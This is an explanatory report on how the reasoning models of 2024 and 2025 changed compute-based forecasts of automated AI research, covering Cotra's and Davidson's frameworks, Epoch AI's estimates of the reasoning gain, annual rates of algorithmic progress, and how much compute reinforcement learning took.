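# How reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 changed estimates of the compute needed for automated AI research

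## Compute requirements for automated research and what reasoning models added

In automated AI research, AI systems develop new AI systems by writing the code, designing and running the experiments, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Forecasters follow it closely because AI that could do all of this might speed up the development of its own successors. Nobody can say in advance exactly how capable such a system must be, so many forecasters use computation as a stand-in for capability. They estimate how much computation it would take to train the system and when a company will be able to buy that much.

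Compute is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations by a computer. Totals are so large that writers use a short notation, such as 1e36 for a 1 followed by 36 zeros, and count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Until 2024, developers improved language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) mainly by enlarging pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its added ability from learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. Models of this kind are called reasoning models. OpenAI previewed a stronger one, o3, in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Forecasters who had used the growth of training runs to estimate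 the compute needed for automated research then had to decide whether and how to revise their estimates.

### How a compute-based forecast works

The forecaster starts with a compute requirement, the amount of training compute at which a named level of automation should become possible. Training compute includes all the compute used to produce a model, in both pre-training and reinforcement learning. The forecaster then projects supply, the size of the largest training run in each future year. The forecast date is the year in which supply reaches the requirement. Since nobody knows the requirement to within even a few orders of magnitude, careful forecasters use a probability distribution instead of a single number, which gives a probability for each year.

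Raw operations are a poor measure of supply, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from each one. Forecasters therefore separate physical compute, the operations that the chips actually carry out, from effective compute, which multiplies physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to some base year. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, offers the illustration that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. His supply equation has three factors:

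effective compute in the largest run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is the product of these factors, so their growth rates add. In Davidson's simplified calculation, which leaves out any help from AI itself, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 later, or roughly 0.5 on average. At that average rate, a shortfall of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years to close.

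Forecasters can account for better algorithms in two ways. They can hold the compute requirement fixed at its level for base-year algorithms and let effective compute grow, as Davidson does, or they can measure supply in physical FLOP and lower the requirement a little every year. Davidson notes that the two methods are equivalent, which is true as long as each improvement is counted only once.

Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the compute a trained model uses to work on a task. Published compute requirements almost always refer to training compute, but automation needs both. When Davidson writes that AI could "readily automate" a share of tasks, he means that the AI is capable enough and that there is enough hardware to run the copies needed to replace the people now doing them.

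Forecasts also use different milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses one called Automated Coder, meaning AI that can replace an AI developer's whole coding staff. Full automation of AI research is a higher bar because it includes deciding which experiments to spend computing time on. Automating all cognitive tasks is higher still because it adds the rest of office and professional work. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* uses AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology in general. Some forecasts predict their milestone using a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Estimates for one milestone often appear in discussions of another, which can easily cause an error of an order of magnitude.

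### The requirements before o1

The best-known early estimate came from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, where TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Cotra asked what it would take to train such a model with the architectures and algorithms of 2020, and used facts about brains and evolution to bound the answer. Her most heavily weighted hypotheses share a formula:

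training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per second of human-speed thinking. Cotra centred it on 1e16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. P is the number of parameters, the network's adjustable values, which she centred on about 3e14. K·P^α is the number of training examples, which grows slightly more slowly than P. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how long the model must think on each example before it gets useful feedback.

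H has the largest effect on the result. Cotra considered values from one second to several years plausible, and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. The compute requirement is proportional to H, so a model that learns from four-month episodes (about ten million seconds) needs ten million times as much computation as one that learns from one-second episodes. This is why her neural-network medians range from about 1e31 to about 1e38 FLOP.

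She then assigned weights of 20% to short horizons, 30% to medium and 15% to long. She gave 5% to the computation a human brain performs over the years in which a person learns, 10% to a hypothesis that takes the parameter count from the size of the human genome, and 10% to the computation of all animal brains over evolutionary history. The last 10% was for the chance that even evolution's total would not be enough. She also ruled out values below about 1e23 FLOP, the size of the training run for the game-playing system AlphaStar, and gave less weight to values up to 1e27, reasoning that some company would probably have done it already if so little were enough. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that explained Cotra's and Davidson's work for general readers, gives the median of the combined distribution as 1e35 FLOP.

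Davidson used this distribution to estimate the training compute for AI that could perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He assumed that this would take ten times as much compute as transformative AI, which gave a median of about 1e36 FLOP. For AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, his best guess was 1e32 FLOP. The ratio between the two estimates is the effective FLOP gap, which is four orders of magnitude in his central case and one to eight in his plausible range. He based the ratio on comparisons of brain sizes and the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, evidence he describes as weakly informative.

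Neither figure is a requirement for automating AI research. Davidson's model sets the requirement for research and development in AI software and hardware slightly lower than for the economy at large, so when AI can handle 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it may already handle about 40% of the tasks in that research. The dates for full automation are nearly the same. *Monte Carlo analysis*, which publishes the model's simulation results, gives a median of late 2042 for all research and development tasks and early 2043 for all cognitive tasks. The dates are close even though the requirements differ, because by that stage of the simulation AI is doing much of the research and effective compute rises fast enough to make up the difference within months.

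The two documents also give different base years. The 1e36 figure assumes 2020 algorithms in Davidson's report but 2022 algorithms on the results page. Davidson cautiously assumes that software efficiency doubles every two and a half years, so the two-year gap amounts to a factor of about 1.7, which is small compared with his other uncertainties. A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess of about tenfold software progress a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. If that pace had held from 2020 to 2022, the two readings would differ by a factor of 100, more than the entire gain from reasoning in the example below.

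The same conversion problem affects comparisons between forecasters. In the discussion around *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, one estimate for transformative AI centres on 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. Cotra's median estimate is a thousand times higher, at 1e35 FLOP, but it assumes 2020 algorithms. If algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, those three years account for the entire difference. At Davidson's slower rate, they account for little more than a factor of two, and most of the disagreement remains.

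Davidson reran his simulation with a median compute requirement of about 1e31 instead of 1e36, and the median year for full automation moved from 2043 to late 2033. Each tenfold reduction in the requirement therefore brought the date forward by a little under two years on average.

### How OpenAI trained o1 and o3

OpenAI has published little about its method, but the outline is clear. OpenAI started with a base model from ordinary pre-training and added a stage of reinforcement learning, here called reasoning training. In this stage, the model worked on problems by writing out intermediate steps, and training strengthened the patterns of writing that tended to lead to successful solutions. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's announcement of o1, reported that performance improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem.

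The training mechanics are easier to see in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because its training is public. Stanford's lecture slides *RL for LLMs reasoning* (2026) describe the procedure. For each question, the model produces 16 separate attempts. The algorithm scores them, compares each score with the rest of the group, and adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Over many rounds, accuracy rises. The answers also get longer without any instruction to write more, because longer working receives more reward.

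When a user later asks such a model a question, it writes its chain of thought first, and each additional word requires another pass through the network. *o1 a technical primer*, an outside reconstruction, describes the process as implicit search, in which the model tries an approach within its own text, may detect an error, and goes back. No separate program explores a tree of possible moves, as one does in many chess engines.

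OpenAI extended the same recipe with o3, and its *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning. The passage concerns reinforcement learning, so it probably means that compute for this stage grew tenfold, not the total compute used for the model. OpenAI's system card for the two models reports that they use tools within the chain of thought, such as searching the web or running Python code partway through a problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, OpenAI's McAleese attributed o3's lead over o1 to the larger scale of reinforcement learning.

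So two inputs rose together, training by reinforcement learning and computation per answer, and the older forecasts had a different place for each.

### Three ways to read the gain

One view treats reasoning training as a better algorithm, another technique that extracts more ability from a given amount of training compute. Epoch AI's post, for example, lists the first reasoning models as software progress, alongside the move to the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. A forecaster who takes this view multiplies effective compute by the technique's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have had to grow to produce the same improvement without it.

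The multiplication assumes that the factor is the same at every scale, but there is evidence that for some innovations it isn't. Epoch AI's post cites experiments in which the Transformer's advantage over an older design was 6.3-fold at 1e15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3e16. A gain measured on 2024 models may therefore not hold at 1e32 or 1e36. Adding reasoning as a separate jump could also double-count gains already included in the trend. Existing estimates of software progress do not fully capture improvements made after pre-training, so forecasters who rely on them have some reason to add the jump. The tenfold-a-year guess already allows for those improvements, so forecasters who use it should not.

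**A lower requirement** is sometimes only the result of the other bookkeeping method, which restates the requirement for newer algorithms. But it can also be a claim that automating research was always easier than the forecaster believed. In Cotra's framework, such a claim can be expressed as a shorter horizon length, H. She thought H might turn out short if substitute reward signals worked well, if long tasks could be broken into parts, or if skills learned on short tasks carried over to long ones. If a model trained on problems with quick, checkable answers turned out to manage research projects lasting weeks, that would be evidence for a smaller H, and the requirement would fall in proportion. A large gain on mathematics problems alone is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show whether the skill carries over to long tasks.

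There is an argument for leaving Davidson's 1e36 estimate unchanged. The estimate assumes that experts with 2020 ideas would have had two to five years to experiment with the enormous new quantity of compute before designing their training run. Reinforcement learning and language models both existed in 2020, so those experts would arguably have combined them. If so, the figure already includes some of the benefit of reasoning models.

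A reasoning model gets part of its performance by doing more computation per question, so some of the compute that seems to be saved in training is instead used when the model runs. This practice predates o1. The Stanford slides cite Minerva, an earlier mathematics model, which went from 33.6% to 50.3% on a standard test when researchers sampled many solutions and took the most common answer, though the benefit levelled off before 100 samples. On this reading, o1 made extra computation per question improve performance more reliably.

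Reasoning differs from ordinary algorithmic progress in its effect on running costs. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* observes that better algorithms can yield cheaper, faster or more capable copies. Longer chains of thought raise capability but make each answer slower and more expensive. A single figure for effective compute does not show this difference in running costs.

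### Counting a tenfold gain once

A hypothetical example shows how much the accounting method matters. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 1e26 physical FLOP, using algorithms ten times as efficient as those of the base year, so the model has 1e27 effective FLOP. A forecaster estimates that automated AI research requires 1e32 effective FLOP, which at current efficiency means a training run of 1e31 physical FLOP. Reasoning training then yields a compute-equivalent gain of ten (the real gain may differ). For simplicity, assume that the reinforcement learning itself uses almost no compute and that the gain is the same at every scale.

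| Where the forecaster puts the gain | Model's effective FLOP | Published requirement | Physical FLOP needed to meet it | Years left at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 1e27 | 1e32 | 1e31 | 10 |
| In the algorithms | 1e28 | 1e32 | 1e30 | 8 |
| In the requirement | 1e27 | 1e31 | 1e30 | 8 |
| In both | 1e28 | 1e31 | 1e29 | 6 |

A forecaster can count the tenfold gain either as algorithmic progress or as a lower compute requirement. Either way, the necessary training run shrinks tenfold and the date comes two years closer. Counting it both ways turns it into a hundredfold gain and brings the date four years closer. This mistake is easy to make when the two numbers come from different people, for example when one author has already lowered the requirement because of o1 and another has raised the figure for current effective compute for the same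 reason.

The algorithm row also shows why a published requirement is a poor guide to whether the forecaster's view has changed. The requirement is 1e32 both before and after reasoning training, and under this method it would stay there however large the gain, because it is defined in terms of base-year algorithms. Yet the physical compute still needed has fallen from 1e31 to 1e30. The revision appears only in the effective compute that the forecaster assigns to current models, or in the assumed efficiency of the algorithms.

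The example becomes more complicated if the tenfold gain appears only when the model does a hundred times as much computation per task, the proportions Davidson used to illustrate this tradeoff. The training run still shrinks to 1e30 FLOP, but hardware that could have run a million automated researchers now runs ten thousand. AI able to do the research would arrive sooner, but it might not be able to replace the whole research workforce any sooner. Davidson did not expect a shortage of hardware. On his best-guess figures, by the time anyone could train a model at 1e36 FLOP, there would be enough hardware to run about ten trillion copies of it.

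A year before o1, he had already allowed for trading training compute for test-time compute. His 1e36 estimate is for AI that performs every task without extra thinking time. A separate setting in the model lets abundant test-time compute reduce the training needed for full automation, by what he estimates is one to three orders of magnitude. A forecaster who leaves that setting on and also credits all of o1's improvement to algorithms counts the longer thinking twice, even though the published requirement is still 1e36.

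## Measuring the reasoning gain as extra training compute

The tenfold gain assumed in that example is close to the best-known measurement. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI (2025) compared o1 with GPT-4o, the older OpenAI model it was probably built on, to estimate how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to reach o1's scores.

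### From a test score to a quantity of compute

Within one family of models, more pre-training compute reliably brings higher benchmark scores. The rise is S-shaped, because a weak model scores near the level of guessing and a strong one runs into the maximum. Ho and Berg collected the training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models and fitted a sigmoid, the standard S-shaped curve, to the points. They then found the reasoning model's score on the curve, read off the compute that goes with it, and divided:

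compute-equivalent gain = compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score ÷ training compute of the base model

On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level, the answer for o1 at its highest thinking setting was about 9x.

Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, replacing o1 with other reasoning models, and also applied it to Anthropic's Claude models. Their estimates ranged from 1x (no gain) to 100x and centred around 10x. A 10x gain is plausibly more than developers got from the Transformer on these benchmarks. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the base model's training compute, so including it would only reduce a 10x gain to a little over 8x.

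The largest values correspond to training runs that nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text to pre-train a model at many times the present scale. They are also the least stable. If ten times the compute raises a test score from 50% to 73%, then on the same curve, going from 95% to 98% also takes about ten times the compute. At such high scores, a few questions with wrong answer keys can therefore change the estimate severalfold.

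Ho and Berg list other problems. They had too few data points to fit a curve for the Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok models, and no compute estimates for Google's Gemini. Meta's Llama family had no clear reasoning model, which left only two companies. The pairs are also partly guesswork, since OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. Some test questions may have leaked into the training data.

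The fitted curve probably understates the gain, because OpenAI improved its pre-training methods from one GPT model to the next, and part of the curve's rise came from those improvements rather than from more compute. A curve for compute alone would climb more slowly, so matching o1's score would take more compute than the fitted curve implies.

The 10x figure is therefore rough and could be off by perhaps an order of magnitude in either direction. Epoch AI doesn't seem to have replaced it. Its list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, runs to September 2026 and has no later estimate of the reasoning gain.

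### Which tasks gained

The compute-equivalent gain from reasoning depends on the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its largest thinking allowance, had a gain four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. To see how widely reasoning helps, Ho and Berg checked every benchmark in Epoch AI's collection that had scores for both a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart. About 10% showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points.

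The benchmarks with little benefit included GeoBench, in which a model guesses where someone took a photograph, and a test of creative fiction. Mathematics answers are easy to check, so developers can reward correct ones during reinforcement learning, but it is much harder to reward a good short story. This probably explains the broad pattern but not every case, since reasoning models also did better on a test of physical intuition from images and on one of open-ended answers.

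The sample also favours reasoning training, because benchmark designers like closed questions with checkable answers, where such training works best. The 10% figure therefore probably understates the share of real work that gained nothing.

Newer models show a similar pattern when only the length of thinking changes. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark study, scored each thinking setting of a model separately on a shared ability scale. Moving from the medium to the high setting added 0.26 units on logical reasoning and 0.22 on quantitative reasoning, but only 0.12 to 0.13 on world knowledge and spatial tasks. In the simplest version of such a scale, a gain of 0.26 units raises a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 56%, and a gain of 0.12 raises it to 53%. GPT-5.4 Pro's highest setting scored only 0.012 units above the one below it, well within the margin of error.

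None of this measures AI research directly. Ho and Berg expect the returns to stay larger in mathematics and programming, and programming is a big part of AI research. Full automation also requires choosing experiments, where feedback is slow and ambiguous. If the gain were tenfold for programming and close to zero for choosing experiments, a forecast for Automated Coder could change a lot while a forecast for full automation barely changed.

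### Splitting the gain between training and thinking

Claude 3.7 Sonnet uses the same trained network whether users turn its "extended thinking" on or off, so comparing the two modes is one way to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking.

Ho and Berg assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. Anthropic had called the new model, with thinking off, an upgraded version of the old one, which makes the assumption plausible but not certain. If so, the gain from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 with thinking off shows the effect of training, and the further gain from turning thinking on shows the effect of longer thinking. They divided the total gain at each of three thinking allowances by the gain with thinking off, and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally.

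The two gains multiply, so splitting a tenfold gain equally gives each a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. With an equal split, reasoning training was equivalent to roughly three times the training compute, and longer thinking added another factor of three. Longer thinking also used more compute each time the model ran, because the model produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens (the fragments of text it writes one at a time) with thinking on as with it off.

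This changes how much of the gain a forecaster can count as ordinary algorithmic progress. The tenfold gain in the earlier example saved two years. Reasoning training alone would save one of them, and saving the other requires 10 to 20 times the computation on every answer.

Even the first factor includes some extra thinking, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as many tokens with the feature off as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Ho and Berg mentioned this as a source of uncertainty but did not correct for it.

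The philosopher Toby Ord did make the correction in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), using the same two models and Epoch AI's data. He plotted each version's score against the average number of tokens it wrote, with the tokens on a logarithmic scale. The versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell close to a straight line, so each doubling of tokens added about the same number of points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell slightly below the line. Its vertical distance from the line is the gain from training at a fixed length, and the rise along the line from there is the gain from longer thinking.

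| Benchmark | Points from training at equal length | Points from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The gain on MATH level 5 required chains of thought up to 30 times as long. Ord warns that a straight line can't fit the whole range, because scores are limited to between 0% and 100%, and that this makes the 92% on Mock AIME too high. A sigmoid fits better there, but with every sigmoid he tried, training still contributed much less than longer thinking. If Anthropic had also improved the base model between the two releases, some of the gain attributed to training would be due to that improvement, and the case for longer thinking would be stronger.

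Ord works in percentage points and Ho and Berg in multiples of compute, so the two splits are not directly comparable. A rough conversion is to assign training the same share of a tenfold compute gain, on a logarithmic scale, as its share of the percentage-point gain. Training at equal length is then worth between 1.2x and 2.4x, depending on the benchmark, rather than Ho and Berg's 3x. In the earlier example, that saves about two to nine months. The conversion assumes that the scores lie on the steep middle part of the compute curve and that each test had the same total gain, neither of which is quite true.

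Ord's correction seems right to me as a matter of cost, and wrong if someone reads it as saying that reinforcement learning did little.

Ord himself says the training also taught the model to use such long chains of thought productively. All 34 points gained on MATH level 5 therefore depended on the training, and 28 of them also require extra inference compute each time someone uses the model.

The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from three tests and one pair of models from one company. Ord says it would be more important to compare successive generations of reasoning models, to see whether ten times more reinforcement learning raises the whole line or only extends it. Outsiders can't isolate that effect because each new release also contains other improvements.

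In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Denain replies to a related essay by Ord. He accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer chains of thought, but argues that the added cost doesn't last. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took about 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Each token cost more with the later model, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. Denain estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed level of capability generally falls 5x to 10x a year. Part of the saving comes from distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate the reasoning of a larger one. He concedes that heavily distilled models are more brittle and tend to look better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

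This reply does not undermine Ord's split of the 2025 gain, but it weakens the inference that automated research would stay expensive to run, because a year's delay could cut the running cost by most of an order of magnitude.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a longer task needs more tokens for the same reason that it takes a person more hours. If an AI system spends ten times as much on a task that would cost ten times as much in human labour, it is no worse value than before. On this view, only a rise in cost relative to the human cost should count as inference scaling, and the post suggests that most progress in 2025 was probably not of that kind. The post uses invented data to illustrate the argument, so its claim about 2025 remains a conjecture. The argument does little to change the reading of Ord's table, because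 both models answered the same questions and the human cost was therefore the same. It matters more for anyone who extends his percentages to research projects that take days.

### What the annual rates include

Ho and Berg measured a single jump, whereas most forecasting models use a yearly rate of software progress. Whether a published rate already includes the jump depends on how the researchers measured that rate.

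The older rates come from pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of ordinary text. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. The study leaves out gains from stages after pre-training, and its data end in 2023, before o1.

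Newer data would not have fixed this, because a model can get much better at solving problems without getting better at predicting the next word of a web page. A loss test also scores each prediction immediately, so the model can't think first. Measuring o1 this way could miss most of what distinguishes it from GPT-4o.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also worked with loss and did not cover reasoning models, but their results bear on how to combine a reasoning gain with other gains. They tested a set of improvements one at a time and multiplied the gains to get 21.7x, but the same improvements together in one model gave only 7.9x. Improvements to pre-training may overlap with reasoning training in the same way. If so, a forecaster who multiplies a full tenfold reasoning gain by a full pre-training gain will overestimate the combined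 gain.

They also traced 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help more as compute grows. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* converts their results to efficiency gains of about 2.2x a year at 1e23 FLOP.

Benchmarks can register what loss misses. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then modelled capability as

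C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the capability gained per unit of log compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Llama models, each trained at several sizes with one recipe, and got 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential gives a fall in required compute of about 6x a year. Among the models with the best algorithms for their time, the figure was 9x.

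Reasoning models play a large part in this result, since every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was one. Their full scores enter the calculation, but F excludes test-time compute, so the benefit of longer thinking is included in b and counted as better algorithms. The slope k is estimated entirely from models without reasoning training. It is also the weakest part of the estimate, because the three Llama generations, taken separately, imply rates from 1x to 50x a year.

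The published scores allow a rough check on Ho and Berg's estimate of 10x. GPT-4o scores 1.77 on the scale, and o1 at its high setting scores 2.28. With k at 0.168, that difference is equivalent to about 21 times the training compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.97, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large thinking allowance scores 2.22, a difference equivalent to a little over 4x. These figures include the effects of every other change between the releases, but they fall on either side of 10x and are based on a much wider set of tests than Ho and Berg's.

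Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but they placed the change in April 2024, some months before OpenAI released o1. Their method is imprecise, and on simulated data with no acceleration it detected one 38% of the time on average. Still, it would be rash to attribute the whole speed-up to reasoning models.

The highest rate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. The post used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how quickly the smallest training run that reached each level of capability shrank. A weighted average across the levels gave about 60x a year, and the median was 16x. The post's forecast for the following year was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

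This rate includes reasoning models at their highest thinking effort but does not count the compute used for their extra tokens. It also measures how quickly developers catch up with existing models. Those developers can learn from an existing model's outputs and know that the goal is reachable, while the developers of the first system to automate AI research will have neither advantage. A forecaster who used 60x a year to project the frontier would probably put the date of automated AI research much too early.

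*The Price of Progress* (2025) accounts for the length of a model's output by measuring the cost of running a whole benchmark, so a model that writes ten times as much costs more to run. The price of a given score fell 5x to 10x a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, the researchers attribute around 3x a year to algorithms. That nearly equals the older pre-training figure, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that the match is a coincidence, since the older figure concerns the cost of training and the newer one the cost of use. The same post places long reasoning among changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". This is fair for skills that no realistic amount of pre-training would produce, but the saving can be measured where a smaller model with reasoning training matches a larger one without it.

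| Estimate | What falls each year | Are reasoning models included? | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training compute for a given performance | No | About 3x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, as converted by Epoch AI | Pre-training compute for a given loss | No | About 2.2x at 1e23 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Training compute for a given capability score | Yes, with thinking uncharged | 6x (1x to 50x) |
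| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | Training compute for a given capability score | Yes, with thinking uncharged | 9x (3x to 40x) |
| MIRI | Smallest training run that matches a level already reached | Yes, with thinking uncharged | 16x to 60x |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a given benchmark score, after removing hardware and competition | Longer answers count as a cost | About 3x |

Reasoning models could account for most of the difference between the first and third rows. A single tenfold gain, spread over the three years from 2023 to 2025, multiplies the annual rate by a little more than two, which would raise it from 3x to about 6.5x. The agreement with the third row is only suggestive, because the ranges are wide and developers also improved their training data over the same years.

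If the arithmetic is roughly right, a forecaster who projects growth of 6x a year into the 2030s is assuming another improvement as large as reasoning about every three years. A forecaster who keeps the older rate of 3x a year and adds a single tenfold jump for reasoning would assign the same effective compute to the models of 2025, but would expect about one-eighth as much by 2028.

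## How much reinforcement learning compute reasoning models used

Whether another jump as large as the one from reasoning training can happen depends partly on why the first took so little compute. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI put the gain at roughly tenfold, from a training stage that probably added under 20% to the base model's compute. Reinforcement learning might simply be a very efficient way to turn compute into ability. Or developers may have used so little compute on it before that the first few tenfold increases added almost nothing to the total. In the second case, further gains will require much more compute once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the training budget, so forecasters can't assume that progress will continue at the rate seen from o1 to o3. The public evidence is mostly indirect, but it favours the second explanation.

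### What DeepSeek spent on R1

OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute o1 took, so outside estimates lean on DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as o1 on benchmarks. Ege Erdil reconstructed its cost in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, written soon after the model's release in January 2025. He multiplied the number of tokens the model wrote during training by the cost of each one:

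compute = rounds × questions per round × attempts per question × tokens per attempt × active parameters × FLOP per parameter per token

Erdil read about 8,000 rounds and an average of 4,000 tokens per attempt from DeepSeek's charts. He took the other two figures, 1,024 questions per round and 64 attempts per question, from an earlier DeepSeek project. The base model, DeepSeek-V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and Erdil allowed 8 FLOP per parameter, half for generating the token and half for learning from it. His estimate came to about 6e23 FLOP, or around $1 million of chip time. Pre-training had taken about 3e24 FLOP and $5 million, so reinforcement learning added roughly a fifth to both.

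Erdil said he was least certain about the batch size, and his figure now looks too high. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero (the model from the first reinforcement learning run), 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for preparing fine-tuning data, a total of $294,000 at $2 an hour. The base model had cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pre-training compute.

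Chip-hours can be converted only roughly into FLOP. If the chips had run at the 23% of peak speed that Erdil calculates for pre-training, R1-Zero's run would have used about 1e23 FLOP. The true figure may be much lower, because generating long answers one token at a time leaves much of a chip's capacity unused. For a smaller model trained in a similar way, DeepSeek reports 32 questions per round and 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts where Erdil had assumed 65,536. With 512 attempts per round, his formula gives only about 5e21 FLOP for R1-Zero, which would mean that the chips ran at under 1% of their peak speed. R1-Zero's run therefore plausibly used something like 0.2% to 4% as much compute as pre-training.

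All of these figures leave out experiments, and inventing reasoning training surely took more compute than one successful run of it. DeepSeek's $294,000 doesn't include its earlier tests of the method on a 30-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* found that final training runs used a minority of research and development compute at two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

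### When reasoning training catches up with the budget

Josh You, writing for Epoch AI in May 2025, asked how long such a small training stage could keep growing quickly. His main evidence was a chart from OpenAI's launch of o3, which plots scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against training compute. On the chart, the final version of o3 has ten times the compute of o1. He argued that the axis must refer to reasoning training alone, because the earliest version of o1 shown had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%. A model with that little total training compute would have solved almost none of the problems.

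OpenAI released o3 only four months after o1. Josh You compared that pace with the growth of the largest training runs overall, which had passed 1e26 FLOP and were growing about 4x a year. Because reasoning training is part of a model's total training compute, its growth has to slow to about 4x a year once it makes up much of that total.

To judge how far away that point was, Josh You used Erdil's estimate of 6e23 FLOP for R1 as a rough guide to o1. He also cited Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in January 2025 that "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains" and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. The slowdown could come within a year or so, You concluded, if reasoning training was within about three orders of magnitude of the frontier.

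If reinforcement learning compute grows 10x every four months and total training compute grows 4x a year, the first gains three orders of magnitude a year and the second gains 0.6, so the gap closes by 2.4 orders of magnitude a year. The table starts in May 2025 with total training compute at 1e26 FLOP.

| Assumed size of the largest reasoning training stage | Gap to 1e26 FLOP | Months until it closes | Date |
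|---|---|---|---|
| 6e24, if o1 used as much as Erdil's R1 and o3 ten times more | 17x | 6 | November 2025 |
| 6e23, Erdil's estimate for R1 | 170x | 11 | April 2026 |
| 1e23, R1-Zero's chip-hours at pre-training speed | 1,000x | 15 | August 2026 |
| 5e21, R1-Zero with the smaller batch | 20,000x | 22 | March 2027 |

Because growth is so fast, an error of a factor of 100 in the starting point shifts the date when the gap closes by only ten months. After that, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months instead of four.

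*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) finds a similar turning point by looking at total training compute. If reasoning training starts at 1% of pre-training compute, which Ord thinks is about right for the first models, then increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. A developer would barely notice that increase.

| Reinforcement learning ÷ pre-training | Total training compute, with pre-training = 1 | Rise in the total from the last tenfold step |
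|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5x |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2x |

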